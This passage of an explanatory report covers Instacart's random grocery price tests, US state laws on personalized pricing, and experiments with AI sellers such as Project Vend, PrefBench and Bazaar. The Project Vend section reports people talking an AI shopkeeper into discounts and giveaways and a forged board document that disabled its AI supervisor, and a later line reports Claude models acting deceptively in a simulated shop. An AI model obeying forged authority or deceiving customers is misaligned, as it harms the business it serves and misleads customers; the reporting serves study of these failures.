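The researchers found that cart totals varied by about 7% on average, and 7% of $17,424 is about $1,220. (The totals in the table give an average gap of 6.3%, or about $1,090.)

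This 7% is the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive cart. The $1,200 is therefore the difference over a year between a household that always gets the lowest total and one that always gets the highest. Consumer Reports' *Investigate Instacart's AI pricing of groceries* (2025) calls it a "swing", which is accurate on that assumption. But the joint report also describes it as an extra cost, and Fox Business' *Instacart’s AI pricing experiment drives up costs for some shoppers, study says* warns that families could unknowingly pay $1,200 extra. Instacart objected that the researchers had used an unusual basket and extrapolated the results of short, random tests to a full year.

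If customers really did change groups often, the arithmetic supports Instacart. Suppose a household places 50 orders a year of about $350 each, and each time is randomly charged either 3.5% more or 3.5% less than the middle price, or about $12 above or below it. Over the year, these differences mostly cancel out. In about two years out of three, the household's annual total will be within $86 of the middle, and it will rarely be more than $170 away. To overpay by $610, half of the supposed swing, the household would have to be charged the higher price on all 50 orders.

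If customers stayed in one group for months, the losses would add up much faster. The volunteers' screenshots captured a single session, so they don't show whether customers stay in one group. Even if they do, most households would not be in the most expensive group. At the North Canton Target, nearly 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals, and the average total was about $86, only 2% above the minimum.

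It is also unclear whether the tests raised grocery bills, because the researchers didn't know what each item would have cost without a test. Instacart said most customers saw the standard price. *Same Cart, Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a presentation by two members of the investigating organisations, contrasts this with the finding that 92% of shoppers in Seattle would have paid more than the lowest total. Both statements can be true. For example, if $4.89 was the normal price of Wheat Thins, then 62% of shoppers saw the standard price and the other 38% got a discount.

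The larger cost to customers may come after a test, when the retailer raises the price of crackers for everybody. The investigation did not cover such increases, and the retailer could just as easily make one after learning in some other way what shoppers will pay for crackers.

### Random prices and personalized prices

The investigators compared prices across shoppers of different ages, races, genders, incomes and levels of experience with Instacart, and found only small differences that could easily be chance. Prices varied between customers, but the data do not show that they were personalized, so the evidence does not support the term "surveillance pricing", which news reports often used for the tests.

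The check was too weak to rule out personalization, because the researchers had 193 shoppers, no shopping histories for the Safeway tests, and no way to examine more detailed data such as how someone had reacted to earlier prices. Gardner and Gedye point out that Eversight's patents describe grouping customers by income, household size and purchase history. Instacart replied that the patents use broad language to keep options open. Patents normally do this, and being able to use personal data is not evidence of having used it. But customers would see the same kind of screen if a company switched from random groups to groups based on income.

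Outsiders could test for this more directly with accounts that are identical except for one feature. For example, testers could use 50 accounts to buy premium brands for a month and another 50 to buy the cheapest ones, then look up the same cart on all 100 at once. If prices were random, average prices would be similar for the two groups. Such a test would be slow and would cover only the features the testers thought of, so a regulator that can demand the company's records has a large advantage.

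Instacart told the investigators that food brands advertising on its platform may use data about customers' behaviour to decide who gets a promotion. It argues that using data to lower a price is fundamentally different from using it to raise one. But a customer who pays $5.00 while a neighbour gets a personal $1.00 coupon may not see much difference, particularly if the shop set the $5.00 price knowing that many customers would have coupons.

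### Which objections remain

Secrecy is the strongest objection. Eversight told retailers on its web page that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment" and called the price differences negligible. Instacart does disclose, through each retailer's pricing policy, that online prices may be higher than in the shop, but not that another customer may see a lower price. Assigning prices at random does not make the test any less secret. A retailer could announce that it is testing prices, or refund the difference afterwards. In the crackers example, refunding $0.40 to each of the 900 customers would leave the shop with $900 from them, compared with $1,000 from the other group, and it would still have the results of the test.

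Unequal treatment is less objectionable here than with personalized prices, because a random test doesn't single out people who are poor, loyal or in a hurry, and the differences roughly even out over many orders. Still, the most expensive Seattle cart cost $9.59 more than the cheapest for reasons unrelated to the groceries or the shopper. Shops have long charged different prices at different branches, but customers can compare branches and choose the cheaper one.

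Customers also had no way to contest a price. In a letter posted on the Senate Democrats' website, Senator Chuck Schumer asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, for receipts that show how price tests affected each item and a one-click refund for anyone charged more. Customers aren't entitled to the lowest price in the way they are to a refund the company owes them, and they can refuse to buy. But they can't sensibly decide whether to shop elsewhere if they don't know that the price they see is a test.

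It was unclear who should have answered such a complaint. Instacart said retailers control their prices, but Target, which ran two of the five stores in the investigation, told the investigators it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added an amount for its own costs, and had been testing how much to add. House Oversight Democrats wrote to Instacart's chief executive that this raised serious questions about the company's role in setting prices.

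These objections would hold even if the software made no mistakes, so they will not weaken as AI improves. Requiring an employee to approve each price would not answer them. People at Instacart and the retailers had already chosen to run the tests, and an employee who approved a $4.89 box of crackers would have nothing more to tell the customer. A rule that everyone sees the same price would address all three objections, but it would make price research slower and less precise.

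### The end of the tests and the FTC's inquiry

Reuters reported on 17 December 2025 that the FTC had sent Instacart a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information, about Eversight (The Star, *FTC probes Instacart's AI pricing tool, source says; shares drop*, 2025). Instacart confirmed the next day that the FTC had asked about its pricing tools, according to Canadian Grocer.

Also on 18 December, Instacart agreed to refund $60 million in an FTC case unrelated to its price tests. CBS News' *Instacart to pay $60 million in refunds* reports that the FTC accused the company of advertising free delivery that was not free, failing to honour a satisfaction guarantee and enrolling customers in paid subscriptions without consent. Instacart denied wrongdoing.

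On 22 December, Instacart ended all tests of item prices on its platform. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores and, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, test discounts and promotions on customers. In July 2026, Instacart promised that people shopping from the same store at the same time would always see the same item prices. This is company policy, which a new owner could change. DoorDash has since proposed to buy Instacart for $17 billion, according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Urged to Prevent 'Two of the Biggest Ripoff Machines'*.

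By early December 2026 the FTC had announced no findings about the tests. Los Angeles Times' *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others* (2026) reports that in August the agency proposed a policy that would require businesses to disclose personalized pricing and the kinds of data behind it. Purely random tests may fall outside both that policy and recent state laws against prices based on personal data.

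On 28 October the FTC also ordered nine companies, including Instacart, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they set prices. Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026) describes this as a study, not an accusation, but the companies must answer, mostly by mid-December. The questions cover A/B tests, which are random comparisons like Instacart's. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* reports that most of the questions cover the period since January 2023, so the answers could show how long shoppers stayed in one price group and whether the companies ever used personal data to help assign them to it.

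## Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and New York: laws against prices based on personal data

In 2026, Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey each banned some prices based on personal data. New York's legislature passed a broader ban in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by 24 November, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026). She has until 31 December to act, the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports. All four measures restrict the data used to set a price, so they would probably have allowed Instacart's random tests. They apply whether or not an employee approves the price.

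The retail analyst Neil Saunders says in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) that personalized pricing is not that widespread among mainstream retailers. But AI has made it easier for those that want to try it.

### When personalized prices help buyers

Suppose an item costs a shop $4 and two people want it. One would pay up to $10 and the other up to $6. If the shop must set one price, it can charge $10 and earn $6 from one sale, or charge $6 and earn $2 from each of two sales. It earns more at $10, so it charges that and the second person goes without. If the shop knows what each person would pay, it charges one $10 and the other $6. It then earns $8, both people get the item, and the first pays no more than before.

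Now suppose the second person would pay $8. At a single price of $8, the shop earns $4 on each of two sales, or $8 in total, which is more than the $6 from one sale at $10. Both people would then buy without personalized prices. Personalization would only make the first person pay $2 more, which goes to the shop.

In this example, the shop earns 2 × ($7 − $4) = $6 from two sales at $7, the same as from one sale at $10. If the second person would pay between $4 and $7, personalized prices add a sale. If the second person would pay more than $7, personalized prices only move money from the first person to the shop.

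Even the extra sale does little for the second person, who pays $6 for something worth exactly $6 to them. They come out ahead only if the shop guesses too low and charges, say, $5.50. More accurate AI would find more of these extra sales but leave customers with less of the benefit from each. This objection to personalized pricing therefore becomes stronger as AI improves, unlike the problem of wrong answers about refunds, which become rarer.

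Competition limits what a shop can charge, because someone offered an item for $10 can buy it elsewhere for $8, but only if customers have a reason to look.

Retailers can use details as small as mouse movements and items left in an online cart to estimate what someone would pay, according to Federal Trade Commission findings cited in the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). Consumer Reports found that the supermarket chain Kroger infers shoppers' incomes, family sizes and education, and one shopper's profile ran to 62 pages. The profile shows how much information Kroger has, but it doesn't show that Kroger sets individual prices.

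### Prices that differ between protected groups

Personalized prices can also discriminate by race, sex or another legally protected characteristic. This can happen even if the shop doesn't intend it or record the characteristic. If people of one race tend to live in certain postcodes, software that sets prices by postcode may charge them more on average.

One remedy would be to require that, among customers who cost the same to serve, each group faces the same mix of prices. The shop could still charge different prices within each group.

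Such a rule helps some customers and hurts others. Suppose the person who would pay $10 is a man, the one who would pay $6 is a woman, and each is typical of their group. The shop must now charge them the same price, so it charges $10, and the woman, who used to pay less, no longer buys. If she would pay $8 instead of $6, the shop charges both of them $8 and the man saves $2.

A separate discrimination clause in the Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* bars the shops covered by the act from using data about a protected characteristic in a way that denies a customer an advantage others get. The clause applies to everything these shops sell and includes data that reveals the characteristic "by implication", so it could cover a postcode used as a substitute for race. New York's bill simply requires personalized discounts to comply with existing anti-discrimination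 law.

### What each law covers

| | Sellers covered | Banned practice | Enforcement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Food shops of at least 15,000 square feet and grocery delivery services | Using personal data to set a higher price for untaxed food | Attorney general; up to $10,000 per violation, $25,000 for repeats | 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and food delivery services | Setting a customized price from personal data, apart from permitted discounts | Attorney general | 1 July 2027 |
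| New Jersey | Sellers of groceries and related necessities | Varying prices according to personal data | Attorney general and customers; $10,000, then $20,000 | 1 August 2027 |
| New York (unsigned) | Most businesses | Using an algorithm and personal data to offer customers different prices | Attorney general; up to $5,000, then $20,000 | 180 days after becoming law |

Maryland's law, signed on 28 April, is the narrowest. It calls the banned practice "dynamic pricing", but it does not cover prices that rise for everybody at busy times. Its ban on using a customer's data to charge higher prices covers only untaxed food, so it applies to a supermarket's rice but not to its shampoo.

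Connecticut's law, signed on 4 June, covers retailers in general. Other businesses, such as gyms, may still personalize prices under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-130* (2026), but if they use personal data to raise a price they advertise online, they must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA".

New Jersey's law began as a bill on merchandise and services generally, but legislators narrowed it to groceries and related household necessities, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act Prohibiting Surveillance Pricing for Groceries* (2026). Governor Mikie Sherrill signed it on 23 July. The law also pauses new uses of electronic shelf labels for a year from February 2027 while a state agency studies them. Shelf labels are largely a separate issue from prices based on personal data, since a label normally shows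 every shopper the same price.

New York's bill, the One Fair Price Act, is the broadest. It covers most goods and services, but exempts insurers and lets lenders price credit according to creditworthiness. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) also bans collecting or sharing personal data for surveillance pricing. Companies that supply the pricing software are also liable if they recklessly disregard a client's violations.

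The laws differ in enforcement as well as scope. Maryland must give a shop 45 days to correct a violation before taking action, so a shop that stops in time pays no penalty. New Jersey is the first state to let customers sue over surveillance pricing, according to EPIC's *NJ Governor Signs Grocery Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group that campaigned for the law, considers this robust enforcement, but customers have little reason to sue if they don't know what others paid. The attorney general may also need inside information to find violations.

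On 12 November, New York City's council passed a ban much like the state bill, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has indicated he will sign it. It would go further by requiring businesses that offer personalized discounts to let customers ask what personal data went into a price, and how. The rule would take effect a year after he signs it, with penalties of up to $1,000 for each affected customer or transaction. Of these measures, it comes closest to accountability, because customers could ask for an explanation without first proving an overcharge.

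### Raising the list price and then discounting it

Maryland bans a "higher" price but doesn't define what the price must be higher than. Suppose a shop sells coffee to everyone for $8. It then raises the list price to $10 and sends a personal $2 coupon to customers it thinks would otherwise stop buying. The rest pay $10. These are the same prices as in the second example above, but the shop can present them as a discount for some customers instead of an increase for the others.

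The other three measures require a discount to start from a genuine price. In Connecticut, the seller must have advertised that price regularly for a "reasonably substantial period", and New York's definition is similar. The New Jersey Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026) rules out a fictitious price set to make a later reduction possible.

These definitions stop a shop from inventing a $10 price overnight, but it can still charge many customers $10 for months while sending coupons to others. Consumer Reports criticises Connecticut's law for this, because it lets retailers use personal discounts to attract or keep customers. New York's bill makes this harder by limiting the data a discount can be based on and requiring the shop to give the discount to everyone who meets the disclosed conditions.

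Maryland also exempts a price offered to a customer who agrees to provide personal data in exchange. The American Economic Liberties Project calls this a loophole in *Gov. Polis's Surveillance Pricing Veto Aligns with Big Tech*. The criticism is fair if customers consent by tapping through the terms of a supermarket's app, since few would realise they had agreed to a personal price.

### Four prices under the four laws

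The differences are easiest to see with ordinary offers from a large grocer that sells both in its shops and online.

| | Maryland | Connecticut | New Jersey | New York (unsigned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty discount | Allowed | Allowed if customers choose to enrol and the terms are posted | Allowed if offered openly | Allowed with limits on the data |
| Senior discount | Probably allowed | Allowed if the terms are posted | Probably allowed if offered openly | Allowed if customers identify themselves as seniors |
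| Random price test | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| Coupon for an abandoned cart | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Banned |

Under New York's bill, a shop could offer a loyalty program member $1 off her next bag of coffee because she buys coffee there every month. It would have to disclose that it used her past purchases and give the same discount to every member with a similar record. It could not combine her purchases with an estimate of her income, even to give her a lower price.

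Connecticut's law expressly permits discounts for broad groups such as seniors, students and veterans, so a shop could offer 5% off to customers over 65. New York's bill also permits such discounts, but customers must identify themselves as seniors. The shop could not guess from someone's purchases that they are over 65 and lower their price.

Maryland's law does not clearly allow the age-based discount. The discount is not a higher price, but the clause on protected characteristics has no list of exemptions, and legislators removed a provision protecting group discounts, according to ICSC's *Surveillance Pricing Legislation Gains Momentum as States Wrap Up 2026 Sessions* (2026). A 40-year-old could argue that the shop used their age to deny them an advantage. Legislators probably did not mean to end such a familiar discount.

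In a random price test, half the shoppers see crackers at $4.89 and half at $4.69. The assignment doesn't depend on anything about the customer, so the price is not based on personal data in any ordinary sense. However, a website may use an account or device number to keep each shopper in the same group. New York's bill defines personal data as including anything that can reasonably be linked to a particular customer or device, so under a strict reading it could apply to the test.

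The Instacart tests helped build support for these laws. In WHYY's *New Jersey Gov. Sherrill signs the Fair Price Protection Act*, Sherrill cites an estimate from the Instacart investigation that a family could spend $1,200 more a year on groceries. The investigation found no evidence that personal data affected the prices, so New Jersey's law may not cover the best-known example its governor gave for it.

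A shopper abandons an online cart of groceries, and the shop emails her a code for 10% off. Maryland bans only higher prices, and Connecticut permits discounts meant to keep a customer or win one back. Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm* says Connecticut's law also requires the shop to post the terms of such a discount. But that requirement is in the act's clause on public, group and loyalty discounts, so a shop could argue that it doesn't have to post the terms of the cart coupon.

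New York's bill would ban a coupon offered to a customer because she abandoned her online cart, according to a memo from the attorney general's office reported in WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026). The bill allows discounts based on past purchases, but an abandoned cart contains only items she considered buying. The shop could still email her about a sale open to everyone.

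The cart coupon also has the most uncertain economics. If she left because $80 was too much, the coupon produces a sale that both sides want. If she was only interrupted and would have come back, she gets a discount that customers who paid straight away did not. The shop can't be certain which happened, and shoppers who learn how the system works may abandon their carts on purpose.

### A notice instead of a ban

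Since 10 November 2025, New York has had a lighter rule that requires businesses to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" with a personalized price. The attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation, but must first send a letter demanding a correction. The new bill would replace this requirement with the ban.

The National Retail Federation, a trade group, challenged the notice under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make businesses say things. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025, treating the notice as a factual statement that the state could require.

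A ban may be harder to defend. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz cites a recent federal ruling that blocked New York's ban on rent-setting software and treated the software's price recommendations as commercial speech. The firm thinks the most vulnerable parts of New York City's new ban are those covering software suppliers, data processing and the advertising of personalized offers. It does not name the basic ban on charging prices based on personal data as one of them.

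The notice is easier to defend in court but gives customers little information. In the first example, the person charged $10 and the person charged $6 would see the same words, and neither would learn who was paying more. Connecticut's "INCREASED" is more useful because it gives a customer a reason to look elsewhere. But Connecticut doesn't require that notice when the price is the regular market price, so a gym that raised its list price and then sent coupons to some people would not have to show it to the rest.

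The FTC's proposed policy of August 2026 also relies on disclosure to customers. Mondaq's *Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands As FTC Previews Activity* contrasts this with the view of Samuel Levine, New York City's consumer protection commissioner, that neither federal enforcement nor the state's notice deals adequately with the harm. The article also reports that Seattle's council has approved a ban for grocery chains with at least 20 locations.

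### Whether discounts would disappear

Businesses mainly argue that the bans would end discounts. The Business Council of New York State's *The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts* (2026), written about an earlier version of the state's bill, agrees that companies shouldn't use personal data to charge someone more than the standard price, but objects to restrictions on charging less. Mike Durant, who represents New York's grocers, told WXXI News that his members would stop offering loyalty programmes, partly because the bill requires shops to offer discounts "uniformly" to eligible customers.

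Governor Jared Polis vetoed Colorado's bill on 2 June over a similar objection. The bill would have banned prices and wages based on personal data. In his letter, quoted in Colorado Newsline's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026), he wrote that it would "punish differentially lower prices, not just higher prices". He favoured a narrower law against charging someone an unfair and significantly higher price. Maryland's law is close to what he favoured, but a shop can get around it by raising list prices.

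EPIC's *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) replied that Colorado's bill exempted a long list of discounts. New York's does too, and according to the attorney general's memo, shops could still send "just for you" coupons for products a family often buys. The threat to abandon loyalty programmes is therefore hard to believe. Shops run these programmes because they bring customers back, and most shops could probably rewrite the terms to comply.

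Polis's objection is stronger when a discount depends on data that the law bars shops from using. In the first example, the person who would pay only $6 gets the item because the shop knows that $10 is too much for them. If the shop can learn this only from their browsing, then under New York's ban they would not get the item and the shop would lose a sale. The case for a ban depends partly on how often personalized prices add sales and how often they just raise what existing customers pay.

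In *Governor Hochul*, an opinion piece in the Bronx Times, the sponsors of New York's bill write that the job site ZipRecruiter increased its profits by 84% after using data about location, industry and benefits to set prices. A company can also earn more by choosing a better single price for everybody, so the 84% doesn't show how much ZipRecruiter gained from charging customers different prices, or how many customers paid less.

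NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, argued that New Jersey's Consumer Fraud Act already covers exploitative practices. But fraud law works best against false statements, and a personalized price can be accurate. A customer may pay the $10 she was shown without knowing that the shop would have charged her $8 if it had known less about her.

### What an employee's approval would change

If pricing software uses a customer's browsing history to suggest a price and an employee approves it, the price is still set "completely or in part" by an algorithm using personal data under New York's bill. The rules in Maryland and Connecticut don't depend on an algorithm, so an employee who read a customer's online profile and typed in a higher price for rice could break either law without using AI.

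New York's bill would not cover some prices set by human judgement. For example, a furniture seller who sizes up a customer in the shop and haggles over a sofa isn't using an algorithm. AI systems that negotiate prices are harder to classify, because they may respond only to the customer's offers or may also use what the company knows about the customer.

As with Instacart's tests, even if an employee approved each price, the customer would not know that someone else was paying less. Approving each price would also be impractical, because a supermarket with 30,000 products and 100,000 online customers has three billion possible personal prices. Employees could realistically review only the rules that produce them.

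People can do more before and after the price appears. Before launch, they can decide which data the software may use and compare the average prices it gives different groups. After the price appears, a customer who asks why she was charged $10 needs an answer from someone who knows what data the software used and can correct the price if the software should not have used that data.

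## Project Vend and PrefBench: AI sellers that negotiate prices

Laws on personalized pricing protect customers from paying too much. Haggling is another form of per-customer pricing, and a company that lets an AI system do it also risks charging too little, because customers can talk the system into a bad deal. In experiments since 2025, AI sellers have given in to persuasion and also settled for low prices when nobody pushed them. Ordinary software can limit what customers gain by persuasion, but it doesn't make an AI system good at choosing prices.

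### The office shop run by Claude

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let one of its LLMs, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, and published the first results in June 2025. They called the experiment Project Vend and the AI shopkeeper Claudius.

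Claudius could search the web for products, keep notes on its cash balance, email Andon Labs for stock and help, and chat with customers on Slack. It chose what to sell and could change any price at the checkout. Customers could therefore negotiate prices with the system that set them, and nobody had to approve the result.

Employees talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and many others then used the discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. Even without persuasion, it sold some metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without looking up what they cost. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online.

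One of Claudius's discounts gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. To break even on a discounted sale, the shop had to set the list price a third above cost, or $4.00 for an item that cost $3.00. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it grant requests too readily. ServiceBench's agents similarly tended to offer goodwill before finding out what had gone wrong.

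### Better tools and an AI supervisor

By December 2025 the shop rarely had a loss-making week, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and given Claudius better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. When someone asked for a new product, it had to research the price and delivery time before answering. This made prices higher and waits longer, but Anthropic counts it among the most effective changes.

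Anthropic also added a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, to supervise Claudius. Seymour told Claudius to get approval for all financial decisions and never to price below a 50% margin, meaning that an item could account for at most half its price in costs. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the number of refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Seymour approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. The fall in discounts overstates the improvement, because a full refund costs the shop more than a discount on the same item. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of Seymour.

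Anthropic changed many things at once, so it is hard to tell how much each change helped. Its employees had also grown tired of pressing for deals, which a shop can't expect of the public. Some had moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price. One asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans such contracts.

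### A newsroom test and later shops

The Wall Street Journal's reporters tested Claudius for three weeks and did much more damage. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that Claudius started with $1,000 and could make individual purchases of up to $80. That limit didn't apply to the prices Claudius charged, and the reporters persuaded it to set them all to zero.

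Anthropic's AI supervisor, Seymour, did not solve the problem. A reporter forged the minutes of a board meeting that suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions, according to To Vima. Both agents accepted the document, and everything became free again. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* puts the losses at more than $1,000.

A later agent from Andon Labs resisted this kind of trick. Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* how about 25 journalists at Fortune magazine tried to break it before a conference. The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead, but it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived at once. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said he doubted that humans could run the original vending business much better. He has an interest in saying so, because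 his company now offers software for running businesses with AI agents.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco where a Claude-based agent called Luna decides what to sell and how much to charge, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The shop has no price tags. Customers pick up a phone and ask Luna what an item costs, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026). There is no sign that Luna charges customers different prices, but a customer can't easily check what price Luna quoted the previous one.

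Luna seems to have learned to price tungsten cubes. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said the cubes cost the shop $162 and sell for $225, a margin of 28%. If those figures are right, the shop no longer sells cubes at a loss.

The shop as a whole still loses money. Its original $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which also quotes a reporter's complaint that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. But the rent is $7,500 a month and visitors found almost no customers, so the losses are not evidence that people talk Luna into low prices. The best-known mistakes at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm also involved stock. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the café's AI manager ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

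Even if newer models are harder to cheat, they may not be honest with customers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that several recent Claude models behaved deceptively while running a simulated shop.

### PrefBench: a buyer with a hidden limit

Stories about one shop can't show how well LLMs choose prices in general. Lei (2026), in *PrefBench*, tested this with 7,500 simulated negotiations over packages of options for a Mercedes-Benz, such as paint, wheels and seats. The seller is an LLM, and the buyer is a simpler program. Each negotiation works as follows:

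1. The seller sees the package's list price, its cost (always half the list price) and a rough description of the buyer, including age and income bands.
2. The seller names a price.
3. The buyer accepts if the price is within a hidden limit. Otherwise the buyer rejects it, makes a counter-offer or walks out.
4. The seller can make a new offer, accept a counter-offer or walk away. It has up to five turns, and the buyer's limit tends to fall as the bargaining goes on.
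5. The seller's score is its profit, which is the final price minus the cost, or zero if there is no deal.

The instructions tell the LLM to maximise profit, open with an ambitious offer and not aim only for quick acceptance.

Lei compared three LLMs with two simple programs. The random program usually picks a price between about $3,800 and $60,000. The concession program opens at 2.2 times the list price and lowers its price in equal steps towards 1.1 times, adjusting its offers if the buyer makes a counter-offer.

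| Seller | Deals closed | Average profit per negotiation | Average profit per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession program | 72.7% | $14,774 | $20,328 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.0% | $6,749 | $6,816 |
| Random program | 57.7% | $6,572 | $11,392 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 | $5,988 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | $4,514 | $4,514 |

The LLMs closed nearly every deal because they asked for such low prices. Kimi K2.6 finished all 7,500 negotiations on its first turn, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 7,408.

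Suppose a package has a list price of $12,000 and costs the seller $6,000, and the buyer would pay up to $20,000. An LLM offers it for $11,000, the buyer accepts at once, and the seller makes $5,000. The concession program starts at $26,400, then lowers the price to $23,100 and then to $19,800. If the buyer rejects the first two offers without leaving or making a counter-offer, and then accepts the third, the seller makes $13,800.

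The concession program risks losing the buyer, but it can earn more than the LLM even if most buyers leave. If six out of ten such buyers walk out, it makes 4 × $13,800 = $55,200 from the other four, while the LLM makes 10 × $5,000 = $50,000 from all ten. A manager who counted only closed deals would prefer the LLM, even though it made less money.

DeepSeek V4 Flash's average profit fell to $4,143 when Lei gave it a longer, more explicit prompt warning that quick sales at low prices can reduce profit. A stronger DeepSeek model with reasoning switched on earned an average of $5,232 in a smaller test of 100 negotiations.

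The comparison with the concession program is somewhat unfair to the LLMs, because PrefBench's buyers are unusually generous. If each option is equally likely to appear, the average package has a list price of about $13,700 and costs the seller about $6,850. To make its profit of $20,328 per deal, the concession program would then have to charge about $27,200 on average, twice the list price. Few real buyers would pay that much when they can look up the list price.

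By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek V4 Flash sold at roughly the list price. These LLMs didn't find out how much buyers would pay, though their prices would look normal in a showroom. A shop that charged every simulated buyer the list price would probably earn about as much as the best LLM without negotiating.

### Bazaar: low prices without persuasion

Stronger models also undercharge when customers can't argue with them. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 LLMs on Bazaar, a simulated market from the payments company Visa. An LLM merchant competes with three simple programs for 24 customers over about 80 rounds. It offers each customer a version of a product at a price, and the customer takes the best offer. The merchant then learns who won and at what price, but not the most the customer would have paid.

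The most profitable merchant, Claude Opus 4.6, earned $2,976, less than a third of what a merchant could have earned if it knew every customer's preferences and every rival's offer. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 78% of the sales, compared with 68% for Opus, but earned only $2,614 because it made less on each one.

Longer reasoning raised GPT-5.4's profit from $266 to $1,936. The model won many more customers but also gave up more money by undercharging them. Bazaar doesn't allow prices below cost, so a price floor set at cost would not have prevented the undercharging. Customers can't plead for a discount, so a tendency to please customers doesn't fully explain why LLMs set low prices.

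Thompson sampling, a statistical method from 1933, learns from wins and losses which offers work. It earned $1,426, beating six of the 11 LLMs at their basic settings. A company that wants better prices could therefore let conventional pricing software set them and use the LLM only for the conversation.

Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that Bazaar's pricing resembles price discrimination. They argue that it differs because the agent learns only from each customer's past product choices, not from who the customer is, and because customers pay different prices for different products. They still recommend checking whether protected groups end up paying more.

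The argument is only partly convincing. The agent also chooses how much profit to make on each customer, so two people who want the same version can pay different prices. New York's unsigned bill would probably treat a purchase history linked to a particular customer as personal data.

### When customers bring their own AI

Customers may soon have AI agents that haggle for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents then bargained on Slack without checking back with anyone and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

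Anthropic ran three more versions of the market as tests. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences in a market where half the items sold for $12 or less. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

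The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, and the others rated theirs at 4.05, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Colleagues who volunteer to trade with each other may be easier to satisfy than ordinary customers. But like Instacart's customers, a shopper whose agent bargains badly may never learn that others paid less.

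Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to whether items sold or at what price. This finding and PrefBench's result with a longer prompt suggest that a company can't make a weak negotiator strong by telling it to be tough.

Companies should also expect customers' AI agents to be more persistent than people. Suppose each attempt to get an improper discount has a 1% chance of working. A person who gives up after five attempts succeeds about 5% of the time, while an agent that makes 200 attempts succeeds about 87% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) and can then share the successful wording with others. An AI seller that resists 99% of attempts is therefore not safe enough unless something else limits the size of the discount it can give.

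### Price floors, approval limits and list prices

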